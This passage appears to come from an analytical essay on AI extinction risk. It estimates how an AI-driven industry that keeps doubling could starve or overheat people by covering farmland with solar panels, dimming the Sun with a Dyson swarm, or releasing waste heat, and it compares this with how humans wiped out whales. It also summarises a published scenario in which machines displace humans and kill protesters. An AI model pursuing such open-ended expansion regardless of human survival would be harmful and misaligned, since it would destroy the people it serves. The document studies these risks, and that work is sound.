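Solar farms achieve this even though they waste most of the light. Leger and colleagues calculated from records of more than 600 sites that a typical farm converts only 4.1–5.6% of the sunlight on its whole area, mainly because of the gaps between rows, but also because of dust, heat and electrical losses. An AI that left no gaps could convert much more. The plastic film in Binder's minimal system would average about 40 watts per square metre, over 200 times as much as wheat.

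Solar panels store about ten times as much of the sunlight they receive as crops do, even when their output is turned into fuel. Grain keeps for years, but electricity has to be used at once or stored, so *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement* (Blankenship, Tiede and Barber, 2011) compared crops with panels that split water into hydrogen, which can also be stored. The panels converted 10–11% of the light that hit them into hydrogen, while crops typically stored no more than 1% of a year's sunlight, counting the whole harvestable plant. An AI would also have no use for most of what makes grain valuable to people.

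Better crops would narrow the gap only slightly. Blankenship and colleagues put the practical limit on converting sunlight at 4.6% for plants such as wheat and rice, and 6% for plants such as maize, which use a more efficient form of photosynthesis. A field at these limits would store about as much energy as today's solar farms deliver. But panels are improving too. Those now on sale convert about 24% of the light that reaches them, according to a press release on the German news service idw, and the research institute Fraunhofer ISE reports a record of 34.4% for a module made with cells designed for space.

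### One body and one plot of land

The ground that feeds a person is worth far more to a power-hungry industry than the person's body:

| What an AI could take from one person | Energy |
|---|---|
| The body, burned once | 465 MJ of heat |
| 1,900 square metres of cropland under panels, every day | 2,400 MJ of electricity |
| The same land over 30 years | 26 million MJ of electricity |

The land row uses the Californian figure of 14 watts per square metre for solar farms. At that rate, a solar farm on one person's cropland would take less than five hours to produce as much energy as the person's body holds. One square metre would take a year.

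Solar companies already pay to take land out of farming. Stid and colleagues found that large arrays left landowners about $2,700 per hectare a year better off than farming did, counting rent and the farming costs they avoided. Smaller arrays, whose owners sold surplus power to the grid under generous rules, brought in $124,000. The arrays displaced enough food for 86,000 people, though nobody involved intended this.

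Nobody went hungry as a result, either. The arrays took only 0.1% of the valley's farmland, and Stid and colleagues point out that when one region grows less, prices rise and farmers elsewhere grow more. Data centres also use little land. The blogger Andy Masley estimates that by 2028 all those in the United States will occupy about 3,600 square kilometres, equal to 0.3% of the country's prime farmland.

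But the market protects food supplies only while people can pay for them. Suppose a data centre with its own panels and batteries costs $60 billion and covers 8,000 hectares. Its owner could pay $250,000 a hectare for the land, far more than farmland costs almost anywhere, and add about 3% to the total cost.

### How quickly the land would go

People now use energy at a rate of about 19,000 gigawatts. Solar farms as productive as California's would need 1.3 million square kilometres, or 1% of the world's land, to supply that much. Building them would leave farming almost untouched.

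An industry that keeps doubling would soon need far more land. Today's solar panels produce about 240 gigawatts on average, so by the same measure they cover roughly 0.01% of the land. Their area would have to double 13 times to cover all of it. After ten doublings, seven eighths of the land would still be free, and the last three doublings would take the rest. Clamons calculates that if solar power kept growing at its current rate, by about 2070 it would need more light than the whole Earth receives, though he expects growth to level off before then.

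Even if an AI took land in the order least harmful to people, they would have little time left at the end. The table assumes that the panels double once a year, the pace that Davidson and Hadshar at Forethought estimate for robots early in an industrial expansion. The areas come from the FAO.

| Land, in the order taken | Share of all land | Running total | Time left before panels cover everything |
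|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, ice, barren and built-up land | 32% | 32% | 20 months |
| Pasture | 25% | 57% | 10 months |
| Forest | 31% | 88% | 2 months |
| Cropland | 12% | 100% | none |

In this example, the world's cropland would all disappear in the last ten weeks, which is less than one growing season. If the panels doubled every four months, it would disappear in about three weeks. Grain stores usually hold a few months' supply, so people would probably begin to starve after the last field had gone.

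But an AI would have little reason to leave cropland until last. Fields are flat, sunny and close to roads, and many are near power lines, so they are among the easiest places to put solar panels. Stid and colleagues note that the US regions where solar power has grown fastest are often among the most productive for farming.

### What an AI could use instead of fields

An optimizer could build solar farms on deserts instead. Our World in Data counts 14% of the world's land as desert or other barren ground. Covering all of it with solar farms like California's would supply about 14 times the energy that people use now, a limit that energy use would reach in less than four doublings. Dark panels also absorb more sunlight than pale sand, and studies cited in *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) reach different conclusions about whether solar farms warm or cool the surrounding region.

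The sea would allow less than two further doublings, since it has about 2.4 times the area of the land. Floating panels would need to withstand salt and storms, and long cables would have to carry the power ashore. The panels would do less direct harm to people, who get most of their food from land. But they would block light from plankton, which carry out about half of all photosynthesis by Clamons's estimate. Panels that sealed much of the ocean surface would also reduce evaporation, and therefore rainfall.

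Nuclear power needs much less land than solar power. The Palo Verde plant in Arizona generates nearly 4 gigawatts on 16 square kilometres. That is more than 200 watts per square metre, at least 15 times the output of a solar farm on the same area. An AI that relied on reactors could grow a great deal without using farmland. Its growth would instead be limited by the heat that reactors add to what the Earth receives from sunlight.

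Orbit offers the most room for solar panels. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes a belt of solar satellites in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the ground. The belt would collect more energy than panels on the ground because it is almost always in sunlight, and it would not heat the climate as they do. Launching it would take little energy compared with what it would collect. A film weighing 100 grams per square metre needs at least 6 MJ to escape the Earth's gravity, and in full sunlight at 25% efficiency it would generate that much in about five hours. Even if the rockets used 50 times the minimum, the film would generate that energy in about 11 days. A film tough enough for space would weigh more, but the main obstacle today is the cost of rockets rather than the energy needed.

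If an AI could build rockets as easily as solar panels, it might move into orbit while most farmland was still intact. People would be in more danger from an AI that grew very fast on the ground but took a long time to reach space. Alternatives to farmland, such as deserts and orbit, don't remove the danger from an AI with an open-ended goal, because it could use them and the farmland too.

### Extinction as a side effect of growth

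Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at Toronto, have described how this might happen without any single AI in charge. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they sort events that kill everyone, or almost everyone, into five categories by who intended the killing: nobody, states, other institutions, individuals or AI itself.

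Their unintended scenario begins with language models handling business correspondence by 2026. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, people come to see them as friends, and some countries grant them legal rights. From 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons and soon become the main producers and consumers of goods. Humans end up as a minority of both customers and voters.

Region by region, farming then becomes less profitable than covering the land with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines. Food runs short, and substances that are toxic to people but harmless to robots pollute some regions. People protest but have no economic or political power left, and machines kill some of those who turn violent, treating them as pests. Within a few years after the world abandons farming, most of the remaining people die of starvation or other side effects of the machine economy.

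Critch and Tsimerman present this as a plausible story with illustrative dates, and they don't estimate how likely it is. The killing of violent protesters doesn't fit well in a category for deaths that nobody intends, although it accounts for few of those deaths. The step in which solar panels replace crops is the best supported, because Californian landowners have already made that switch on a small scale.

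The weaker step is the one where people can no longer afford enough land to feed themselves. Solar companies in the Central Valley pay landowners about $1,940 per hectare a year, so matching that rent on the 540 square metres of wheat that feed one person would cost about $105 a year. Almost anyone could pay that, but the rent is low because land is plentiful and panels are the expensive part. If panels became very cheap and land became scarce, rents could rise towards the value of the electricity. Panels on those 540 square metres would produce about 68,000 kilowatt-hours a year, worth about $2,000 at 3 cents each, which is more than many of the world's poorest people spend in a year. Electricity might also become much cheaper, in which case people could keep their fields. The outcome depends on whether people own land or the machines, and on whether governments still protect farmland.

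### Dimming the Sun

An AI that left the Earth's surface alone could still take its sunlight by building a *Dyson swarm*, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed something similar in 1960. The Earth catches only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so the AI wouldn't need the Earth's share, but the collectors might block it anyway.

The share of sunlight the collectors would block depends on their total area. For collectors in random orbits, which sometimes pass in front of one another, *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) gives this share as 1 − e^(−τ), where τ is the collectors' total area divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at their distance. They block 1% of the light when τ is 0.01, 9.5% when it is 0.1, and 63% when it is 1.

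A swarm of solar collectors would have to be enormous to noticeably dim the sunlight reaching Earth. At three tenths of the Earth's distance from the Sun, blocking 1% of the light would take collectors with half a million times the Earth's surface area. At one kilogram per square metre, they would have a quarter of the mass of the asteroid Ceres. Their power output would be about 29 doublings above that of solar farms covering all the Earth's land, so an industry that expanded on the ground first would take crops' land long before their light. Once the swarm blocked 1%, the remaining light would go quickly, since seven more doublings would give the collectors more area than the whole sphere around the Sun at that distance.

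Farming could not survive much dimming, mainly because of the cold. An international comparison of twelve climate models, published in 2013, found that cutting sunlight by about 4% cancelled the warming from a quadrupling of carbon dioxide. This suggests that dimming the Sun by 1% would eventually cool the Earth by between 1.5 and 2 °C, and that dimming it by 3 or 4% would cause about as much cooling as the last ice age. Much smaller drops in temperature have ruined harvests. The eruption of Tambora in 1815 cooled the world by around half a degree, and crops failed across Europe and New England the following year.

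Beyond a certain point, the ice makes the cooling worse by reflecting more sunlight. In 2010, the climate scientists Aiko Voigt and Jochem Marotzke simulated a sudden drop in sunlight on the present-day Earth and found that the oceans would freeze over completely somewhere between a 6% and a 9% reduction. This is one model's result, and extra carbon dioxide would shift the threshold, but a swarm that doubled every year would go from blocking 1% of sunlight to blocking 8% in three years.

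### Heat from the collectors

Collectors that block sunlight also get hot and give off infrared radiation. If a swarm inside the Earth's orbit turned nearly all the sunlight it caught into heat, the Earth could receive about as much energy as before and stay warm. Crops would still die in the dark, because photosynthesis depends mostly on visible light.

A swarm of solar collectors outside the Earth's orbit would not block the Earth's sunlight, but it would overheat the planet by radiating some of its heat back inwards. Ian Marius Peters, a German solar energy researcher, has calculated that a complete swarm there would warm the Earth by 140 °C, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*.

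A partial swarm could be compatible with life. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) describes one at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun that would turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity and warm the Earth by less than 3 °C. Peters told pv magazine that it would cover 22% of the sphere at that distance. He also says that people would need to develop a way to control the Earth's temperature. The swarm would take 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, about 50 times the mass of the asteroid belt, so the AI would have to take apart something the size of a planet. An AI that gave no weight to human survival would also have no reason to stop at 4%.

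### Leaving a gap for the Earth

Leaving a hole in the swarm for the Earth's sunlight would take deliberate effort, according to a note in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's If Anyone Builds It. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth does, so a gap between them would move ahead of the Earth and other collectors would take its place. A gap that followed the Earth is physically possible, but the AI would have to arrange it and also aim the collectors' infrared radiation away from the planet.

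A collector at half the Earth's distance from the Sun completes an orbit in about 129 days. If it shares the Earth's orbital plane, it passes between the Earth and the Sun about every 200 days, and it could avoid blocking the Earth's sunlight by turning edge-on for about seven hours each time. That is a small task for one collector, but every collector that passed between the Earth and the Sun would have to do it on schedule for as long as anyone lived on Earth.

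The gap would also have to be much wider than the Earth, because light reaches the Earth from the Sun's whole disc, which is more than 100 times as wide as the planet. At half the Earth's distance from the Sun, the gap would be about 700,000 km across. It would let through around five millionths of the Sun's light, roughly 12,000 times as much as the Earth receives.

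## Waste heat and the temperature at which people die

An AI that ran on nuclear reactors could make the Earth too hot for people even if it took no farmland or sunlight. Nearly all the energy that machines use, whether in computers, pumps or trucks, eventually turns into heat. This *waste heat* can leave the planet only as infrared radiation, and the Earth radiates more only if it gets hotter.

### The Earth's heat balance

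A planet's temperature settles where the power it absorbs equals the power it radiates:

P = 4πR² × ε × σ × T⁴

P is the absorbed power, 4πR² is the surface area of a planet with radius R, and T is the average surface temperature in kelvin, which is the Celsius temperature plus 273. The universal constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity ε is the share of the surface's radiation that escapes to space, and greenhouse gases lower it.

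For the Earth, the numbers are:

- Sunlight arrives at a rate of about 173,000 terawatts (TW). A terawatt is 1,000 gigawatts, and people use about 19 TW.
- The Earth reflects about 29% of this and absorbs some 123,000 TW, or 240 watts for each square metre of its surface.
- A surface at 288 K (15 °C) gives off 390 watts per square metre. Only 240 of these escape, so ε is about 0.62.

Industry adds waste heat to the power on the left of the equation. One extra watt per square metre over the whole Earth is 510 TW, about 27 times what people use now. Today's waste heat is only 0.04 watts per square metre. The greenhouse gases that people have released have an effect of 2.7 watts per square metre, according to *Waste Heat and Habitability*, by the astrophysicists Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam.

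Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so warming the Earth by 1%, or 2.9 °C, makes it radiate about 4% more. By this formula, one extra watt per square metre warms the planet by 0.3 °C. The real climate warms more than this because warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker ground. Climate scientists' central estimate is that doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the Earth by about 3 °C, or nearly 0.8 °C for each extra watt per square metre. The estimates below use that value unless they come from a named model. By the fourth-power formula alone, the same warming would take about two and a half times as much power.

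### How much heat a person can survive

People die when their bodies retain too much of the heat they produce. In hot weather, sweat does most of the cooling, but it evaporates slowly in humid air. Physiologists therefore use the *wet-bulb temperature*, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in a wet cloth. It is the lowest temperature to which evaporation can cool a surface, and it equals the ordinary air temperature only when humidity is 100%.

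For over a decade, researchers treated a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C as the limit of survival. Skin has to stay at about 35 °C or below to draw heat out of the body, and even soaking-wet skin can't cool below the wet-bulb temperature. Beyond the limit, people overheat within hours. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* (2023) assumes that a body can store about 18 kilojoules of heat per kilogram before its core temperature rises from 37 to 43 °C, which is usually fatal. At rest, a body produces about 1.8 watts of heat per kilogram, so someone who could shed no heat at all would reach 43 °C in about two and three-quarter hours.

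Experiments on volunteers suggest a lower limit. *Greatly enhanced risk to humans* (Vecellio, Kong and colleagues, 2023) used laboratory measurements of young, healthy people who were barely exerting themselves. Their core temperatures began to climb steadily at a wet-bulb temperature of about 30.6 °C, equivalent to 40 °C air at 50% humidity. In hot, dry air the wet-bulb limit fell to between 25 and 28 °C, according to Penn State, where researchers took the measurements.

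Those experiments raised the heat or humidity in steps over a few hours, so it was unclear whether body temperature would keep rising. Meade, O'Connor and colleagues tested this with 12 volunteers in *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation* (2025). They found the wet-bulb temperature at which each person's core temperature began to climb, which averaged about 32.3 °C. They then kept each volunteer in conditions slightly above that point for up to nine hours, and slightly below it on another day. At about 33.7 °C, core temperatures rose continuously, fast enough to cause heat stroke within ten hours. At 30.9 °C they still rose, but heat stroke would have taken more than a day, so the limit depends on how long the heat lasts.

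Some physiologists' models put the limit of survival higher. *HomoTherm* (2026) compares four models of how bodies exchange heat with their surroundings, and three put the limit above 37 °C wet-bulb. These three allow the skin to warm with the core, which lets it shed more heat. But limits for healthy people at rest are a poor guide to who dies in practice. *The existential risk space of climate change* (2022) reports that people died in the 2003 European heat wave at wet-bulb temperatures below 28 °C.

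Vecellio and colleagues used their limits and climate models to estimate how many people would face such heat as the planet warmed. At 4 °C above the preindustrial average, 2.7 billion people would spend the equivalent of at least a week of eight-hour days beyond the limits every year, and 364 million would spend the equivalent of at least three months of such days. The Yemeni city of Al Hudaydah would have about 2,400 such hours a year. With the old limit of 35 °C, the estimate of total exposure would have been about 190 times smaller.

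People could stay alive in cooled rooms, since removing one person's body heat takes only a few tens of watts of electricity, but food is harder to protect. Each degree of warming cuts world wheat yields by roughly 6%, and people could not cool all 1.6 billion hectares of cropland. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid warming of about 6 °C could cause ecosystems to collapse worldwide, and that 12 °C would make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for people and most other mammals.

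### The industrial power that would do it

The Earth is already about 1.5 °C warmer than before the industrial era, so waste heat would have to add 2.5 °C to bring total warming to 4 °C. That would take 3.3 watts per square metre, or about 1,700 TW, which is 90 times present energy use. Total warming of 12 °C would take about 7,000 TW, or 370 times present use. The 7,000 TW figure is rough, because the climate's sensitivity may change as the planet warms.

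Freitas proposed a similar ceiling before he wrote about gray goo. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999), he estimated that machines could safely release at most about 1,000 TW of heat on Earth, and noted that climatologists had suggested 2,000 TW might melt the polar ice caps. Divided among ten billion people, 1,000 TW is 100 kW each, about 40 times what the average person uses today.

### Growth at a human pace

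Physicists have been calculating for decades when waste heat would stop economic growth. *Limits to economic growth* (Murphy 2022) starts from the 18 TW that people used at the time and assumes that power use grows 2.3% a year, or tenfold per century. After 400 years, people would be using as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Soon afterwards, the average surface temperature would reach the boiling point of water, according to the paper's heat-balance formula.

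Murphy, an American physicist, meant this as an argument that growth must stop, and he expects energy use to peak much sooner. He also says that waste heat is about a tenth as large as the imbalance that greenhouse gases cause today. He overestimated the share by dividing the heat by the area of the Earth's disc, which is a quarter of its surface area. The true share is nearer a thirtieth. His dates don't depend on that comparison.

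Balbi and Lingam calculated that if the inhabitants of any planet increased their energy use by 1% a year, the planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of growth. Starting from today's 19 TW, their formula gives 6 °C of warming after about 630 years and 42 °C after about 850. The 42 °C rise would bring the average temperature to 57 °C, at which a planet may start to lose its water to space.

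Abbot and Malani (2025) are more optimistic in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*. They replaced Murphy's boiling point with the *runaway greenhouse*, in which warm seas fill the air with so much vapour that the planet can't shed heat any faster as its surface warms. Estimates from climate models of when this begins range from 10% to more than 21% extra sunlight. Either figure gives a limit of about 300 years at Murphy's growth rate.

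Abbot and Malani then questioned the growth rate. Between 1965 and 2020, the world's population grew by 1.54% a year, income per person by 1.73%, and output per unit of energy by 1.2%, so energy use rose by about 2.1% a year. If population stopped growing and the other trends continued, energy use would rise by only 0.53% a year, and the limit would be well over a thousand years away. In a fuller model, the date depended mostly on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Small changes in that rate moved the date from less than 200 years away to never. Abbot and Malani conclude that physical limits exist but nobody yet knows when growth will reach them.

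Economic growth might also slow itself by producing waste heat. In the model in *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* (Curtis and Lugauer, 2025), heat damages production, so the economy grows more slowly as it warms. In the long run, it grows only as fast as people find ways to produce more with less heat.

These reasons for optimism depend on falling births and on workers being unable to do their jobs in lethal heat, neither of which would slow an AI whose machines build more machines. If its industry doubled every year, it would reach 7,000 TW in eight and a half years, and energy efficiency gains of 1.2% a year would delay that by less than two months. Power stations would also lose little efficiency in a warmer world. For a plant that takes in heat at 800 K, the highest efficiency that physics allows falls from 64% to 59% as its surroundings warm from 15 to 57 °C.

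### Growth at a machine pace

The table repeats the calculation for faster growth, starting from 19 TW. Yearly doubling matches Forethought's early estimate, and monthly doubling is at the slow end of the range for Binder's minimal solar system.

| What happens | Heat from industry (TW) | At tenfold per century | Doubling every year | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 °C of warming, with dangerous heat for billions of people | 1,700 | 195 years | 6½ years | 6½ months |
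| 12 °C, with large parts of the Earth uninhabitable | 7,000 | 260 years | 8½ years | 8½ months |
| Runaway greenhouse | 12,000–26,000 | 280–310 years | 9–10 years | 9–10 months |
| Industry releases as much heat as all the sunlight reaching Earth | 173,000 | 400 years | 13 years | 13 months |

The table gives the times at which industry would reach each level of power. The temperature would rise later, because the sea takes time to warm. If the heat spread evenly through the top 70 metres of the ocean, an industry that doubled every year would cause 12 °C of warming about two years later than the table implies, and one that doubled every month would do so about five months later. People would have less time than this, because they live on land, which heats up faster than water, and most of the machines would probably be there too.

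To release 1,700 TW for a year, an AI would also need about 54,000 EJ of fuel, which equals the low estimate of the world's fossil fuel reserves. At that rate, uranium reserves would last about 16 days in ordinary reactors and two or three years in breeder reactors. To heat the Earth this much for decades, an AI would need fusion, or reactors that could run on ores too poor to mine today. If it burned coal instead, the carbon dioxide would do more harm than the heat. Burning all fossil fuel reserves, about 1,000 Gt C, would warm the Earth by about 1.6 °C and keep it warm for centuries.

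### Solar panels and reactors

Solar power warms the Earth much less than nuclear power does, since most of the sunlight that panels catch would have turned into heat anyway. A reactor releases energy that would otherwise have stayed inside atomic nuclei. A typical nuclear plant turns a third of its heat into electricity, which also becomes heat when used, so each joule of electricity adds three joules of heat.

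A solar panel adds heat only if it is darker than the ground it covers. Suppose a field reflects 20% of the sunlight and a panel reflects 10%. The panel absorbs an extra 10% of the sunlight and turns 20% of the sunlight into electricity, so it adds half a joule of heat for each joule of electricity. On pale desert sand that reflects 40%, it adds one and a half joules, half as much as a reactor does. This calculation leaves out the panel's effects on clouds and evaporation, which are harder to predict.

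Balbi and Lingam worked out the extreme case, an Earth completely covered with perfectly black panels that turn all the light into useful power. The panels would collect 173,000 TW, and their formula gives a warming of about 27 °C, because the Earth would no longer reflect any sunlight. Reactors that released the same power would warm it by about 72 °C.

Solar panels on all the world's land could deliver about 6,000 TW of electricity. If each joule of electricity came with half a joule of extra heat, the panels would add about 3,000 TW of heat and warm the Earth by a further 4 or 5 °C. Reactors supplying the same electricity would add 18,000 TW of heat, which some climate models suggest is enough for a runaway greenhouse. An AI that relied on solar panels would therefore take people's farmland before it made the planet too hot for them, whereas one with abundant fusion power might leave the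 farms alone until the heat killed the crops.

### Boiling the oceans

People who write about AI risk often say that an unchecked AI would boil the oceans. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it would do so to cool its computers. The heat this would take is easy to work out:

- The ocean weighs 1.36 × 10²¹ kg.
- Heating a kilogram of water from 4 °C, close to the ocean's average, to boiling point takes 0.4 MJ.
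- Turning that kilogram into steam takes another 2.26 MJ.
- The whole ocean therefore needs about 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules.

The Earth intercepts 5.5 × 10²⁴ joules of sunlight a year. Boiling the oceans would take about 660 years of that sunlight, even if the Earth radiated nothing to space in the meantime. Burning every living thing would supply one part in 170,000 of the energy needed, and burning the highest estimate of the world's fossil fuel resources would supply one part in 6,000. Fusing about 0.02% of the deuterium in the sea could supply all of it, so boiling the oceans is physically possible for an AI with fusion reactors.

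Waste heat would kill everyone long before it boiled the seas away. An industry that doubled every year from today's level would take about 22 years to release the 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules needed to do that. It would warm the Earth by 12 °C in ten or eleven years, after releasing about one part in 3,000 of that heat.

Boiling the ocean would also be a poor long-term way to cool computers. Each kilogram of water can absorb 2.66 MJ once, and then the steam stays in the atmosphere, where it traps heat. The AI would still have to wait for the Earth to radiate that heat to space.

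### Heat from a fast harvest

Freitas thought that heat would also limit how fast tiny machines could consume the living world. The machines would give off the most heat during the final doubling of their numbers, so the temperature would depend on how quickly they finished it. At his figure of 100 MJ per kilogram built, that doubling would have to take about 20 months to warm the Earth by no more than about 4 °C. Faster machines would run hotter, and would stop at about 100 °C because the water in the organisms they fed on would boil.

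He found this reassuring because people could detect fast-working machines by their heat and would have more than a year to find and destroy machines slow enough to stay cool.

But Freitas's limit assumes far more heat than the harvest could release. He multiplied 100 MJ per kilogram by the mass of all living matter, water included, and got 5 × 10²³ joules. That is five times the energy he thought the biosphere contained, and about 24 times the modern estimate of 2.1 × 10²² joules. The machines could use sunlight to make up the difference, but his formula already counts all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so the extra heat they release can't exceed the chemical energy in the biomass they consume. The last column of the table shows the result of using the modern estimate in his formula.

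| Average temperature of the Earth | Fastest final doubling, by Freitas's figures | With no more heat than the biosphere contains |
|---|---|---|
| 12 °C (4 °C warmer than in his model today) | 19 months | 24 days |
| 27 °C | 4 months | 5 days |
| 47 °C | 6 weeks | 2 days |
| 100 °C | 12 days | 16 hours |

The corrected times are rough, since the formula assumes that the Earth warms up at once. They still make Freitas's argument much less reassuring, because machines could finish in under a month while warming the planet by only 4 °C. Other obstacles, such as the shortage of sulphur and the difficulty of building the machines at all, might slow the machines much more than heat would.

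Whether a harvest would cause catastrophic heat depends on its speed. The living things on an average square metre of land hold 120 MJ, and the air above that square metre takes about 10 MJ to warm by 1 °C. If machines released all the energy within a day or two, the air would warm by up to 12 °C before winds and radiation carried the heat away, and by far more over a dense tropical forest. Spread over a year, the same energy would add less than 4 watts per square metre of land, about 2% of the sunlight the land receives. An AI that cleared forests with ordinary machines over several years would cause little direct warming, but if it burned everything, it would release up to 550 Gt C as carbon dioxide, which would warm the Earth by roughly 0.9 °C.

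### Efficiency, shade and space

There are three ways an industry might keep growing without overheating the Earth, and the simplest is to use more efficient machines. A computer that does the same work with a tenth of the electricity gives off a tenth of the heat. But an AI with an open-ended goal would have reason to run ten times as many computers. Even if it didn't, a tenfold saving would delay the limit by only 3.3 doublings, or a little over three years for an industry that doubled every year. Freitas noted that computers might one day use far less energy if engineers learned to make calculations reversible, which would recover much of the power. That could delay the limit for longer, though mining and transport would still produce heat.

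An AI could also shade the planet. Blocking 10% of the sunlight would cancel about 12,000 TW of industrial heat, more than 600 times what people use now. This would take a sunshade of around 15 million square kilometres, about the size of Antarctica, at the point between the Earth and the Sun where a spacecraft can most easily hold its position. If temperatures stayed steady, crops would probably lose no more than about a tenth of their yield. A sunshade could therefore protect people as well as machines, but only up to a point. Blocking all the sunlight would kill the plants, and Abbot and Malani note that even this would barely delay the limit if industry kept growing exponentially. The machines could then release about 123,000 TW without warming the Earth, but if their heat output doubled every year, they would pass that level about four years after reaching 7,000 TW.

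The only lasting way round the limit is to move industry off the Earth. Heat from machines in orbit goes mostly to space, and Balbi and Lingam, like Abbot and Malani, say that this would get round their limits. The move need not heat the Earth much. Even if rockets used 50 times the minimum energy, launching enough thin plastic solar film to supply 1,000 TW would take about 930 EJ, a year and a half of the world's present energy use. Spread over a year, the launches would heat the Earth by less than 0.1 watts per square metre.

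But the AI would have to make the move before Earth overheated, and Balbi and Lingam leave open whether a civilisation could expand into space that quickly. An industry that doubled every year would endanger billions of people in six or seven years, and one that doubled every month would do so in about six or seven months, plus however long the sea delayed the warming. Even with most of its industry in orbit, an indifferent AI would have a use for reactors on the ground. Computer chips routinely run at 60 to 80 °C, so the AI could let the air around them get much hotter than people can survive.

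## How people have harvested and displaced other species

No one has yet observed an AI choosing between harvesting living things and crowding them out, so the closest evidence comes from humans, who became far more capable than every other species. People have killed animals and cut down trees for what they contain, and have also taken over the places where other species lived.

### Harvest and habitat loss compared

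Ecologists usually sort the direct causes of wildlife loss into five groups: changes in how people use land and sea, direct exploitation, pollution, climate change and invasive species. Most change in land use comes from farmers expanding onto wild land or using farmland more intensively. Direct exploitation means taking the organisms themselves, mainly through fishing, logging, hunting and the wildlife trade.

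IPBES is an intergovernmental body that reviews research on nature. Its *Global assessment report on biodiversity and ecosystem services* (2019) ranks land-use change as the largest cause of harm to nature on land and in fresh water since 1970, followed by direct exploitation. In the sea, the largest cause was direct exploitation, mainly fishing.

Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022), in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, explain how they ranked the causes using the same review. They screened 45,162 studies and kept the 163 that compared at least two causes. Scientists study some causes much more than others, so counting papers would have measured research interest rather than harm. They instead treated each comparison as a match between two causes and ranked the causes by the results of these matches.

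Changes in land and sea use ranked first overall, but their lead over direct exploitation could easily be due to chance. The lead was statistically significant on land alone, while exploitation ranked first in the sea. Exploitation also ranked first in Africa and the Americas, although the differences between regions could also be due to chance. Nearly 30% of the pairwise comparisons went against the overall ranking. The results may also somewhat overstate the harm from exploitation, because researchers tend to monitor the species that people hunt and fish.

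*The global human impact on biodiversity* (Keck, Peller and colleagues, 2025) compares places under human pressure with similar undisturbed places, using data from 2,133 publications. The disturbed places had about 17% fewer species on average, and pollution and habitat change had the strongest effects.

Capdevila, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Halting predicted vertebrate declines requires tackling multiple drivers of biodiversity loss*, tracked 3,129 vertebrate populations. Exploitation affected 31% of them and habitat loss 27%, far more than any other threat. But populations facing only exploitation shrank by about 0.9% a year and those facing only habitat loss by 0.4%, while invasive species were associated with declines of 6% and disease with 4.6%. The uncertainty range for each of these estimates includes growth. When the team simulated removing one threat at a time, removing exploitation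 or habitat loss helped most, because these threats affect so many populations.

Habitat loss is the leading cause of harm to other species on land, and harvesting is the leading cause at sea. Overall, the difference between the two is small. This record is evidence against the view that a more capable species has no reason to bother with the bodies of others.

The damage is also very uneven. WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026) gives the best-known figure, an average decline of 73% in monitored vertebrate populations between 1970 and 2022. Ritchie (2026), in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*, points out that only half of the 35,803 populations shrank and 43% grew, although headlines often report the figure as a loss of 73% of all wildlife. Some species have almost disappeared and others have done well alongside people, so it helps to ask what made the species people pursued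 worth the effort.

### Whales

Whales are the clearest case of people killing animals for their bodies. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that whaling and other hunting cut the total mass of marine mammals about fivefold. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* estimates a fall of about 70%, but it starts in 1850, after centuries of whaling. The nineteenth-century figures should be treated with caution, according to Nature Asia. Blue, fin, humpback and sperm whales accounted for most of the loss and once made up 80% of marine mammal mass, according to Daily Maverick.

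Whalers wanted oil, and a whale holds a lot of it. Under the international quota system of the mid-twentieth century, one blue whale counted as 110 barrels of oil, or about 18 tonnes. By Cole's figures for the human body, that is as much fat as about 3,000 men hold. Lookouts could also spot whales when they surfaced to breathe.

The American whaling fleet peaked at more than 700 ships in 1846, when people burned whale oil in lamps and greased machinery with it. By the mid-1870s it had fewer than 200, partly because kerosene, made from petroleum, had become a cheap lamp fuel from the late 1850s. Whales had also become harder to find, other lamp fuels were already competing with whale oil, and the Civil War and Arctic ice destroyed many ships. Some whalers kept going by selling whalebone, the flexible plates in the mouths of certain whales, to corset makers, until spring steel and new fashions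 ended that trade too.

Whaling grew far beyond its old size once steam-powered catchers and exploding harpoons let whalers take blue and fin whales, which had been too fast for rowing boats. Chemists learned in the early 1900s to harden liquid oils into solid fats, so whale oil could go into margarine and soap. Factory ships processed the carcasses at sea. Robert Rocha and two colleagues estimated in 2014 that industrial whalers killed nearly 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century, including about 760,000 sperm whales, compared with roughly 300,000 sperm whales in the previous two centuries.

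Kerosene had removed one reason to hunt whales, but new technology created others, so the price of lamp oil in 1880 was a poor guide to the value of a whale over the next 80 years. We could similarly underestimate the value of human bodies, since an AI might find a use for them that nobody has thought of. That is less likely, though, because whalers wanted a fat they couldn't make, whereas an engineer able to rearrange matter would need only the elements, which are easier to get elsewhere.

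Soviet fleets had even less reason to keep hunting whales, since the country had little use for much of the meat. But planners set targets by the weight of the catch, and the fleets secretly killed about 180,000 more whales than they reported. A harvest can continue without a net gain if people make the harvest itself the goal.

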